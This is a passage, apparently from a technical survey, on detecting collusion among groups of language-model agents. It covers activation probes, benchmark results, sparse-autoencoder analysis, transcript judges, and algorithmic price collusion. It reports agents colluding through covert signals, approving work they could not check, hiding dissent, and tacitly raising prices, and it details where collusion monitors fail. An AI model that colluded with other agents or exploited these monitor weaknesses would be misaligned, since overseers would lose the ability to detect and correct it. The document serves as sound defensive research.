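All the measures so far use agents' visible behaviour. Agents that have privately agreed on a plan can look ordinary in public until they act on it. A tester with access to the models' activations can use a probe to score each agent for signs of such a plan, but then has to combine the scores into one for the group.

### Combining the agents' scores

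Most probes used for this are linear. A linear probe multiplies each of an agent's activations, z, by a weight, d, and adds up the results:

s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training chooses the weights so that, for example, colluding agents score higher than honest ones.

Suppose honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of ten such scores has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. If two of the ten agents collude and each of their scores rises by 3, the sum rises by 6, or 1.9 standard deviations. If all ten collude and each score rises by only 0.8, the sum rises by 8, or 2.5 standard deviations, which is easier to detect.

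For the highest single score, the order is reversed. Among ten honest agents it averages about 1.5. A rise of 0.8 takes it to 2.3, which hardly stands out, but an agent whose score has risen by 3 usually does. With thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the two rules would catch these shares of colluding groups:

| Rule | Two of ten agents shift by 3 | All ten shift by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
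| Highest score | 72% | 11% |
| Sum of scores | 33% | 58% |

In the first case, adding only the two colluders' scores would beat both rules, with a shift of 4.2 standard deviations. But the tester doesn't know which two to add. Ten agents have 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 possible subgroups of two or more, and the more of them a tester checks, the more likely one is to look suspicious by chance.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) present HELIOS, a framework that treats collusion detection as a choice between two explanations of the agents' scores, either that nobody is colluding or that some unknown subgroup is. They know of no test that is best for every subgroup and think there probably isn't one, because the best test depends on how many agents collude and how far their scores shift. If a single agent stands out, the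 test statistic under their approach is the highest score. If a known number of agents shift equally, it is the average of that many top scores minus the average of the rest.

When the number of colluders is unknown, the tester can try every size. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, do this with a scan statistic, a method first developed for finding unusual regions on a map. For k suspects among n agents,

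S = (suspects' average − others' average) / √(1/k + 1/(n − k)),

and the group's score is the largest S. For any given k, the best suspects are simply the k highest scorers, so ten agents require only nine comparisons. If two agents score 3 and the other eight score 0, S is 2.5 for one suspect, 3.8 for two and 2.9 for three, and the rule picks the right pair. If all ten scores rise equally, however, S doesn't change, because the rule compares the agents only with one another.

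### The NARCBench tests

Rose and colleagues tested five rules on NARCBench, their set of tasks for groups of four agents.

| Rule | How it scores the group |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | Highest probe score |
| Deception Split | Average of the top two probe scores minus average of the bottom two |
| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier using the probe scores' variance, range, split and average |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier using all four agents' activations, in order of probe score |
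| Activation Alignment | Average similarity between pairs of agents' activations, without a probe |

The main task has 50 scenarios in which a committee of agents votes between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In the colluding version of each scenario, two agents have secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. The researchers trained the probes on these committees, then applied them without retraining to six other kinds of group work, including code review, stock analysis and news writing, and to a card game in which two of the four players cooperate through covert signals.

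The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst rule for each of four open models.

| Model | Card game: best | Card game: worst | Group work: best | Group work: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The best rule on the card game scored 0.99 to 1.00 for every model, but the best rule differed between models. Activation Alignment was the best rule for gpt-oss-20b and the worst for DeepSeek. Deception Split scored 0.99 for Qwen and 0.40 for gpt-oss-20b. A tester with a new model would need labelled examples of the collusion in question to know which rule to trust, so the top scores overstate how well a rule chosen in advance is likely to do. These scores also come from only 20 colluding and 20 honest games per model.

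The group-work results are weaker. For Llama, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38 per cent of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Detection on group work was also harder in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the best rule scored 0.635, compared with 0.88 for groups of four. On the card game, all five rules still scored about 1.00.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

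In NARCBench, the colluding agents are told to collude. To test whether the probes also detect collusion that arises without instructions, Rose and colleagues used a set-up by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which two agents review each other's work. A bug cut the agents' messages short, so neither received enough to check the other's work, but they approved it anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of the five rules did no better than chance at identifying those rounds. The other two, Activation Alignment and Sorted Concatenation, scored 0.64 and 0.73.

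It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the probes. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have shown poor judgement instead of colluding. If so, a good collusion probe should score close to 0.5.

A second experiment is even less conclusive. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b agents a message board that included one request for help with a solution that agents weren't supposed to share. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution. The five rules scored between 0.55 and 0.74, but with four positive cases these figures could easily be due to chance. The probe also came from Qwen3-32B, whose activations form a longer list, so the researchers had to cut the list to fit. The same position in two models' activations may not mean the same thing, so even a high score would have been hard to interpret.

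### An instruction to collude, or a decision to collude?

A simpler explanation for the high scores on instructed collusion is that the probes detected the instruction to collude. Every colluder in NARCBench had that instruction, and no honest agent did. A model's activations at the end of a message depend on everything it has processed, including its instructions, so a probe could separate the two kinds of agent perfectly from the instruction alone, whatever the agents then did.

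To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and gave some honest agents forceful personalities. They also trained a probe to tell apart two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither half had the instruction, so this check can't show whether the main probe was detecting the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman added the missing comparison between agents that collude and agents that are invited to collude but refuse. They built 2,500 committee runs from the NARCBench scenarios, with three to eight agents per group, mostly using the small model Qwen3-14B. In 300 of these runs, some agents received the same instruction and private invitation as colluders, plus a sentence saying that they had decided not to go along, and they then refused in the private channel. A probe trained with the NARCBench method scored 0.46 at telling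 colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing.

The same problem affected a second detector, *AcMAS*. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) introduced it to flag agents whose activations diverge from those of normal agents. The detector's code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step. Their version flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers, but only 19 per cent of agents with no special instruction.

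One remedy is to include refusers in the training data as examples of harmless agents. Mohsin and Rahman did this when training a probe, and added other harmless cases such as agents that coordinate honestly in private. The probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' prompts contained one extra sentence, which the probe could have been relying on. So they ran the same messages through the model again with the instruction, the refusal sentence and the private messages removed, and the AUROC fell to 0.61. The same test gave AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80 on code review and on two larger models, so the instruction accounts for most of the signal but not all.

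The removal test may be unreliable because the probe was not trained on messages without their instructions. Another comparison avoids this problem by leaving the instructions in place. In some runs, the agents were instructed to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the worse option. At a threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms, the probe flagged 59 per cent of these runs, compared with 90 per cent of runs in which the agents acted on the instruction.

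### Votes and other shortcuts

Scoring a run late can also inflate the result. NARCBench kept only colluding committee runs in which both colluders had voted for the worse option, and scored them after the vote. Mohsin and Rahman wrote a rule that uses no model and flags any run with a vote for that option. It reached an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion but could detect nothing before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt at collusion before the vote, including the 588 of 1,000 that failed.

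Trivial features can separate colluders from a poorly chosen comparison group. A classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and group size scored 0.883 at separating colluders from ordinary honest agents, but 0.542 at separating them from refusers. Beating chance on the first comparison is therefore very weak evidence that a probe detects collusion. The probe should at least beat this classifier.

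A probe's threshold needs a separate check when the probe is used on a new task. Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on one task and applied it to another with the threshold unchanged, and tested this in both directions. The probe still ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.966, but the false-alarm rates were 2.5 and 4.0 per cent instead of the intended 1 per cent. A tester can correct this by resetting the threshold on honest runs of the new task, which requires no examples of collusion.

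### Evidence that the decision is there too

Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them they could choose whether to comply, in order to look for the decision itself. Every agent had the same prompt, so a probe trained to tell agents that joined from agents that refused could not rely on differences between prompts. The researchers trained this "decision probe" on the clearest cases: 674 agents that both agreed in private and voted for the worse option, and 560 that refused.

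| Comparison (AUROC) | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction in view | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that joined and agents that refused, same prompt | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents trained to collude and agents trained to be honest, no instruction | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The score of 0.73 is good evidence that the activations contain information about the agent's choice, but it is much too low for a usable alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best version of the decision probe caught 45 per cent of attempts, and more training examples didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private, which suggests that it partly detects agreement of any kind.

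The last row of the table comes from the opposite test, in which agents had a collusive goal but no instruction to collude. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and another on honest coordinators' replies. They then gave both copies the same honest prompt. In a pilot, the first copy voted for the worse option 96 per cent of the time and the second never did. Both probes, trained only on instructed agents, distinguished the two copies. The probe trained on instructed colluders still scored 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the worse option.

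So this probe doesn't respond only to an instruction in the prompt. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it detects an active goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. They acknowledge that the probe may instead have picked up some trace of style that the colluders' replies left in the fine-tuned model. The result also covers only ten scenarios. The threshold was again a problem despite the high AUROC, because the probe flagged every run with the collusive copy but also 21 per cent of runs with the honest one.

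An intervention gives some evidence that the model uses what the probe detects. When the researchers erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations while those agents were writing, successful collusion fell from 41 to 26 per cent of runs. When they erased a random direction instead, the rate was 43 per cent. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude, so the direction seems to help agents carry out a plan but isn't enough to cause one.

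None of this settles whether probes can find collusion that develops without instructions. On episodes released by Shi, Zhang and Yang, Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a classifier that counted words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues generated their own episodes from the same set-up and found such open statements in the agents' justifications and reflections in only 2 of 229 cases. The two teams used different runs and looked at different text, so a tester shouldn't assume that uninstructed collusion will be either open or silent.

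### Sparse autoencoders in multi-agent training

Unlike a probe, which detects only what its training labels describe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any time. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as royal titles, so researchers can look for features that change and then work out what they mean.

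Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and betray one another. They trained a large Qwen model to play, then fed the records of its games to a different model, Gemma 3, and extracted Gemma's features. The features therefore describe the text that the trained agent produced, not its internal activations. This means the method also works on agents whose activations researchers can't access.

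The researchers looked for features that became more or less common during training, and had a language model group those with similar meanings. To test the groups, they showed a language-model judge two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. Descriptions of 26 of the 29 groups (90 per cent) significantly improved the judge's accuracy, compared with 45 per cent of single features and 21 per cent of hypotheses that a language model had drawn from summaries of the games. However, in one test the researchers deliberately picked excerpts in which the feature was active, which made the judge's task easier than recognising the behaviour in a random passage.

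People benefited less from the descriptions. When 32 volunteers did the same kind of task, 7 of 12 feature groups and 1 of 6 summary-based hypotheses improved their accuracy. Changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 52 percentage points to a loss of 28, with only about 15 responses per description. Three developers of the game environment had earlier rated both kinds of description as mostly helpful, so a description can seem helpful without improving people's accuracy.

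The features did reveal specific problems. Yan and colleagues compared a successful training run with one that stopped improving. The two runs had similar rewards until the ninth batch of games, but one feature differed between them from the sixth batch onward. It was active when the agent correctly ended a phase of the game, which the agent in the failing run never learned to do. In the successful run, agents earned a small reward for every message and began to send duplicates. They also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

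The method was mainly useful here for helping the researchers work out what to count. A plain text search confirmed both kinds of duplication, and counting the command that ends a phase would probably have given the same early warning about the failing run.

Yan and colleagues also added ten of the behaviours to an untrained agent's prompt, which raised its average score from 38.2 to 43.7. They report p = 0.006 for ten games per condition, but their numbers give that value only with 20 games per condition. With ten, p would be about 0.06 if the reported spreads are standard deviations, so the evidence is weaker than the reported value suggests.

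### Reading transcripts

Transcripts are easier to obtain than activations, and following an idea through them can show which agent passed it to which, which a probe score for each agent would not. Najarro and colleagues point to a simulated society in which researchers used the agents' written memories to trace how news spread and how social ties multiplied.

In the NARCBench card game, the result depends heavily on what the reader is looking for. Rose and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 transcripts of 20 colluding and 20 honest games.

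| What the judge received | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance about the threat | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A description of the threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Examples from the committee task | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Examples of similar card games | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row shows that the transcripts contained enough evidence to identify the colluding groups. The third row is the fairest comparison with the probes, because the probes had also learned only from committees. The probes have a real advantage there, but its size is unclear because the judge had to decide yes or no, while AUROC only measures ranking.

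In other tasks, the text may not contain the evidence. In 57 per cent of Mohsin and Rahman's committee attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the worse option before the vote. To estimate the most that a reader could learn from public positions, they labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on the full record. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the classifier caught 5 per cent of attempts, while the probe trained on instructed colluders caught 86 per cent. This gap is mostly a difference in information, because the probe had access to the effects of a secret instruction that wasn't in the public record. A monitor that could read the prompts could detect the instruction directly.

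### Asking the agents

Agents can also report their views privately. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes discussions in which each agent gives both a public answer and a private one that nobody else will see. If all ten agents answer "A" in public but only six do in private, the consensus share is 1.0 in public and 0.6 in private. The difference measures how much dissent the group is hiding, which can't be seen in the public transcript.

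The private answer is still text the agent chose to write. Asking for "private" and "public" answers on neighbouring lines also suggests that the two might differ, so the prompt itself could cause some of the gap between them. A tester could check this by asking some agents for a single answer after the discussion, without mentioning a public one.

Agents that deceive one another may also deceive the tester. Najarro and colleagues note that self-reports remain unreliable on their own even after training meant to make them faithful, though recent evidence suggests models have a limited ability to report on their internal states. A tester can check self-reports against evidence the agent can't control as easily.

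*Silent Dissent* (2026) uses activations to study agents that give in to a majority on questions whose answer depends on an intermediate fact. In all four models tested, after giving in, an agent often still represented the fact behind its original answer. This remained true when the researchers hid or removed the agent's earlier answer, so the agent was not just rereading what it had written. The paper concludes that stated consensus overstates agreement. It describes the finding as a represented premise, not a belief. An agent can represent something without acting on it, as with the instruction to collude.

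### Which of these measures describe the group

Suppose two agents each choose between plans A and B. Honest agents choose independently, while colluding agents always choose the same plan. If both plans are equally common, an individual agent looks the same whether it is honest or colluding, so a probe reading one agent at a time can't tell the difference. Detecting the collusion requires comparing the two agents' plans.

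Peak Suspicion, Deception Split, the Asymmetry Probe and the scan statistic would all fail here, because they only add up or compare one such score per agent. They can still be useful, since finding one agent with a secret instruction may be enough to stop a group, but the group-level calculation then adds little. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, the highest single score caught 86 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the scan statistic 76 per cent. The scan statistic was better at identifying the colluders, which it did almost perfectly, though mainly because the agents with the instruction stood out.

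The Diplomacy features describe one trained agent, with the other players as its environment. The gap between public and private answers is also a count of individual agents, but it measures conformity, which requires a group because a lone agent has no majority to give in to.

Sorted Concatenation and Activation Alignment use several agents' activations together, so they could in principle detect a relation between agents. Activation Alignment is the clearest candidate because it compares agents directly. However, its high scores on the card game may simply reflect differences in the prompts. In honest games all four players have the same kind of prompt, but in colluding games two have different instructions, which could change the average similarity even if those two never cooperated.

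A tester can check for this by assembling artificial groups from different runs of the same task. Each group would contain two colluders that had their usual instructions but worked with different partners on different plans. Their individual probe scores would be as high as before, so a rule that only adds up individual scores would flag the artificial groups as often as real ones. A measure of the relation between colluders should score the artificial groups lower. The tester would have to mix honest agents in the same way, because any two agents from different conversations will have less in common than two that have read the same messages.

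## Checking a measure against known group outcomes

Any measure of group behaviour needs test cases where the right answer is known independently of the measure. Artificial groups assembled from separate runs are good cases because the tester knows that their members never worked together. The tester can start with the easiest cases and move on to harder ones only if the measure passes.

| Test cases | Where the right answer comes from | What the measure has to do |
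|---|---|---|
| Artificial groups | The rules the tester wrote | Give the right value, and zero when there is no effect |
| Classic simulations | Settings that switch the behaviour on or off | Tell the settings apart |
| Language-model groups | A separately measured outcome | Warn before the outcome, and improve on solo scores and past failure rates |
| New tasks, group sizes and models | A separately measured outcome | Do the same without readjustment |

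### Groups with a built-in answer

Riedl and Rosas recommend checking the software on four small systems before using it on real data. Three of them are the copied bit, the exclusive-or rule and the AND rule from the payment example. In the fourth, two agents each know a different bit of a two-bit answer. This case shows which definition of redundancy the software uses, because minimum mutual information (MMI) and BROJA give different results for it. The AND rule's synergy is also 0.5 bits under MMI but 0.311 bits under another definition that Riedl and Rosas work through.

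Larger groups can also be constructed so that the correct score is known in advance. The table gives the exact scores, in bits, for groups of ten agents that each choose between two options every round. For the agents that switch together, the group signal is the option they share. For the other groups, it is the parity of all ten choices, meaning whether an odd or even number of agents chose a given option.

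| What the ten agents do | Pairwise synergy (MMI) | Practical criterion | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss their own coins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All switch together every round | 0 | −9 | +8 |
| Keep the same parity nine times in ten | 0 | +0.53 | 0 |
| Nine toss coins; the tenth copies the parity of the last round | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last group comes from an example by Rosas and colleagues. All ten choices together completely determine what one agent does next, yet all three measures give zero. No pair of agents reveals the parity, nine coin tosses scramble the next parity, and O-information looks at only one moment. Rosas and colleagues have a separate score for cases like this. It takes the information that the signal V gives about one agent's next state and subtracts what each agent gives by itself:

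D = I(Vₜ;Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xᵢ,ₜ;Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁), summed over all agents i,

using whichever agent j gives the highest value. Here D is 1 bit. A measure that gives zero for this group can still be useful, but its users can't take a zero to mean that the group has no joint influence on its members.

These scores assume unlimited data, so the tester should repeat the check with artificial logs as short as the real ones. Suppose agent C follows the exclusive-or of A's and B's last choices 70 per cent of the time. A and B together then provide 0.12 bits of information about C's choice. In a log of 20 rounds, the small-sample bias is almost as large, about 0.11 bits, and a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect the rule in only about three logs in ten. Twenty rounds are therefore too few to rule out such an effect.

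### The Game of Life, flocks and fish

The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns of cells, called particles, hold together over time. Rosas and colleagues placed two particles facing each other on a grid of 225 cells, varied their types and positions, and ran the game for 1,000 steps. Their group signal recorded which types of particle were present. The types at the start gave 0.99 bits of information about the types at the end. The practical criterion was 0.58 bits, so the individual cells' contributions added up to 0.41 bits.

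The criterion's result was as expected, but this does not show that the criterion detects interaction. A particle's type depends on several cells at once, so a single cell carries little information about it under any rules. Particle types would also persist on a frozen board, where every cell keeps its state. Scoring a frozen board would show how much of the 0.58 comes from the rules of the game.

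Rosas and colleagues also tested the criterion on a standard simulation of flocking, in which ten birds fly towards the centre of the flock, match their neighbours' direction and avoid their nearest neighbour. The group signal is the flock's average position. They varied how strongly the birds avoid one another and found that the criterion was positive only in the middle of the range. It was negative for the most orderly flocks because those birds moved alike, and redundancy lowers the criterion's value.

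Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, corrected for this by adding back the information that all n agents share:

corrected score = Ψ + (n − 1) × (the least that any one agent gives about the signal's future).

This correctly gives −9 + 9 = 0 for the ten agents that switch together. If those agents also hold private bits whose parity persists, the score correctly rises from −8 to +1. Sas and colleagues then repeated the flocking test with the same settings.

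| Avoidance | What the birds do | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Circle in a rigid formation | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Medium | Form a loose, changing flock | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Strong | Move almost at random | 0.34 | Almost the same |

The correction fixes the missed case, but both versions give false alarms when the birds scatter. The correction can also make false alarms worse. In the earlier example with ten independent agents, it would raise the total's score from 0.59 to 1.14 bits.

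Sas and colleagues next scored six schools of ten real fish. The average score was −0.01 before the correction and 0.98 after it. They considered this a success because the fish were visibly schooling. But the test included only real schools, so it can't show whether the corrected score would be lower for fish that ignore one another. A tester could make that comparison with the same data by grouping one fish from each of the six recordings.

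### Raised prices

Language-model groups rarely have a known correct score, but in a simulated market researchers can measure the outcome against exact benchmarks. If π is the sellers' average profit, the profit index is

(π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

Here π_N is the profit under competition, where no seller could earn more by changing only its own price, and π_M is the profit if a monopolist set every price. The index is therefore 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly.

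*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a market with four sellers whose costs are 1 per unit. Each seller earns 0.08 per round at the competitive price of 1.33 and 0.20 at the monopoly price of 2.05. An average profit of 0.14, halfway between these profits, gives an index of about 0.5.

A negative index can result from prices that are too low or too high. Under Lee's demand formula, the index is about −0.4 if all four sellers charge 1.14, which is below the competitive price. It is also about −0.4 if they all charge 3.00, because 93 per cent of buyers then buy nothing. A tester should therefore record prices as well as profits.

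Raised prices are a well-studied outcome. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns the value of each action by trial and error. The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a while, then gradually returned to high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pairs of language-model agents also quickly reached high prices. A prompt that repeated the goal of long-term profit led to higher prices than one that mentioned selling more by charging less. The results held with GPT-5.2 in a later version of the paper.

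The effect also appears when agents choose how much to produce instead of setting prices. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level when GPT-4 ran the firms.

Lee's experiment is well suited to testing group measures because its outcomes vary widely. Lee used cheap models from four companies and ran every same-model market, every two-and-two mixture and one market with all four models, 20 times each. The profit index was 0.79 for Claude markets, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT markets captured none of the monopoly gain, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. A measure that gave GPT markets a low score would match the profit index but would not reflect the high prices buyers paid.

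The mixed markets also test whether a measure identifies the right agent. Gemini opened with the highest prices and drove up prices in its markets, but DeepSeek earned the most because it charged slightly less. A measure of leadership should therefore identify Gemini, while one that only tracks earnings would identify DeepSeek.

### Markets where prices should stay low

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, produced both high and low prices in the same market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Prices stayed high when agents saw the full price history, including their rival's prices, and set a new price every round. Prices fell to near the competitive level when agents saw summaries of past results and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds.

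These two set-ups give a tester cases with and without raised prices, but they also differ in what the agents read. Agents with full histories wrote about their rivals, for example about avoiding price wars, in 94 per cent of their notes, compared with 34 per cent for agents with summaries. A measure that counted these remarks would separate the high-priced markets from the low-priced ones, but further tests showed that the remarks depended mostly on what agents could see. They appeared in 96 to 99 per cent of notes when agents had full histories that showed rivals' prices, and in 3 to 6 per cent when agents had only summaries and could not see rivals' prices.

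So the measure might detect what the agents had been shown, just as a collusion probe can detect an instruction. To pass this check, it should also predict which runs end with higher prices among groups with the same set-up.

Bichler and colleagues also tested simpler learning programs without a language model. Most ended up near the competitive price, but programs that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle. A tester who stopped after 2,000 rounds would label many of these markets as high-priced. One exception was a market with two copies of UCB, a program that favours options whose payoffs are still uncertain, where prices stayed near the maximum.

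High prices don't prove that agents coordinated. In one run, a language-model agent faced a program that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. The agent matched the program's price, the two split each sale, and both reached the maximum price by round 21. Because the program followed a fixed rule throughout, a measure of coordination could correctly give this market a low score. A tester therefore has to decide whether the measure should detect high prices or the way they came about.

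### Shared resources and consensus

Running out of a shared resource is another easily measured outcome. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. The agents can take 10 tonnes each a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tonnes, the stock falls to 80 tonnes at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents take everything.

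A group measure calculated from the first month could give two months' warning of this, but so could the size of the catch, since 60 tonnes is more than the 50 the lake can replace. A measure would be more useful if it gave warning while the catch was still sustainable, for example by detecting that agents were starting to copy whoever took the most.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents compete for a system with limited capacity. Each agent uses a language model to estimate whether demand will stay within the limit, then tries to use the system or holds back. The researchers measured overload for five levels of agent sophistication and a range of capacities.

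Overload rates also need a baseline, because agents can overload a system without affecting one another. If ten agents each toss a coin to decide whether to use a system with room for five, they overload it 38 per cent of the time. If all ten act on the same coin toss, they overload it 50 per cent of the time. A measure should separate these two groups more clearly than the overload rates do.

Consensus in the naming game is a harder outcome to improve on, because a table of one agent's responses already predicts most of it.

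### Keeping the outcome out of the measure

In Lee's market, a fixed formula converts the four prices into profits. Any measure that uses final-round prices therefore already contains the outcome, so predicting the profit index from it does not show that the measure works. The same problem arises when a collusion detector is given the vote it is supposed to predict.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the measure from early rounds and the outcome from late ones. Lee's runs last 200 rounds, so a tester could use the first 50 to predict the profit index over the last 50. The measure should predict this better than the average price over the first 50 rounds does, because markets that start with high prices may just keep them.

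Timing also matters because prices stop varying once every seller settles on the monopoly price. Their entropy is then zero, and so are all the information measures discussed so far, even though buyers are worse off than before. A tester would have to measure the group before it settles, or change one price and record how the other sellers respond.

When someone has to judge the outcome, the judgement and the measure can also share errors. If a language model judges from the transcript whether a group colluded, and the measure counts words in the same transcript, one misleading phrase could affect both. Reid and colleagues recommend checking a language-model judge against human annotators, and repeating the check whenever the system or the judge changes. Where possible, it is better to take the outcome from a separate record, such as sales or server logs.

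The tester's choices are a less obvious source of circularity. A tester who tries several bin sizes, time lags and group signals, and keeps the combination that best predicts the outcome, has used the outcome to build the measure. The tester then needs to check the result on runs that weren't used to make those choices.

### Testing what a measure adds

Suppose a tester has 200 finished runs, 60 of which failed. Half the runs used a model that does well when tested alone, and half used a model that does poorly. The tester also calculated a group measure early in each run and labelled it high or low. The last two columns of the table show two ways the same 60 failures might be distributed.

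| Solo score | Group measure | Runs | Failures, case 1 | Failures, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Low | 80 | 8 | 4 |
| Good | High | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Poor | Low | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Poor | High | 80 | 40 | 44 |

In case 1, the measure adds nothing to what solo scores already predict about failure. Groups with good solo scores fail 10 per cent of the time whether the measure is high or low, and groups with poor solo scores fail 50 per cent of the time either way. Overall, groups with a high measure fail more often than those with a low one (42 per cent against 18 per cent) only because the measure tends to be high for the worse model.

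A regression shows this directly. Let s be 1 for a poor solo score and 0 for a good one, and let m be 1 for a high measure and 0 for a low one. The fitted failure rates are

case 1: 0.10 + 0.40s + 0.00m

case 2: 0.05 + 0.25s + 0.25m.

In case 2, the failure rate is 25 percentage points higher when the measure is high, whatever the solo score, with a standard error of about 8 points. To see how much this improves forecasts, the tester can average the squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise). If new runs fail at the same rates, the expected errors are as follows.

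| What the forecast uses | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Only the overall failure rate of 30% | 0.21 |
| Solo scores | 0.17 |
| Solo scores and the measure, case 1 | 0.17 |
| Solo scores and the measure, case 2 | 0.16 |

Even the useful measure reduces the error only slightly, because it doesn't predict which of the 80 runs with a poor solo score and a high measure will fail. With real data, the tester should fit the regression to some runs and calculate the errors on others, since adding a variable never worsens the fit to the original data. Riedl didn't calculate errors on separate runs for the guessing game regression.

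### New tasks, group sizes and models

A measure that predicts new runs of a familiar kind may still fail on other kinds. Bichler and colleagues wrote a simple rule to imitate the agents that worked from summaries. The rule keeps much of its previous pricing, favours prices that were recently profitable and is cautious about raising them. The researchers fitted the rule to some runs, then used it in place of the language model in others. Its final prices were off by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.033 to 0.074 for the alternatives. However, both sets of runs included the same seven kinds of game, so the result doesn't show that the rule would work against a new kind of opponent.

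To test for that, a tester has to leave out whole models, tasks or group sizes when developing the measure. With Lee's data, for example, they could develop it on markets where all four sellers use the same model and then apply it to the mixed markets. The obvious baseline is the average of the same-model results. A measure could improve on it, because markets that included Gemini had higher profits than this average and markets that included Claude had lower ones. Two GPT sellers were also enough to stop any market from settling.

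The threshold should stay fixed during this test, because changing the task raised the collusion probes' false-alarm rates. A change in what agents can see should also count as a new setting, since it could determine whether prices rose in Bichler and colleagues' market.

Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulations to isolated tests, then to a limited pilot, and finally to full use with monitoring. They recommend investigating any disagreement between stages before going further. They warn that people usually supervise a pilot more closely than the final system, which can hide coordination failures. A measure may show no problems during a pilot only because the supervisors have already fixed them.

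### When bad groups are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on similar numbers of good and bad groups. In use, bad groups may be rare, which changes what an alarm means. If a detector catches a share d of bad groups and flags a share f of harmless ones, and a share b of all groups are bad, the share of alarms that are real is

db / [db + f(1 − b)].

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of bad groups and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and one group in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 groups, 100 are bad and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless groups. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are real. In a test with equal numbers of bad and harmless groups, about 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

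The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent for half the alarms to be real. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes about 3,300 harmless runs with no false alarms. A test with 20 harmless runs, like the NARCBench card game, can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If another detector with the same error rates is run on the 1,089 flagged groups, it should flag 81 of the 90 bad ones and about 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so 89 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. This works only if the two detectors make different errors. If both misclassify honest private coordination as collusion, for example, the second would repeat the first one's false alarms.

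### A ladder of evidence

Riedl and Rosas rank claims about synergy by how much the evidence shows. Detection, the lowest level, shows that an effect exists. Localisation shows where it is, such as in which agents. Causal identification shows what produces it. Control means someone can change it deliberately, and prediction means forecasting what will happen in new cases. The same ranking can be used for other group measures.

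| Measure | Best evidence from language-model groups | Main gap |
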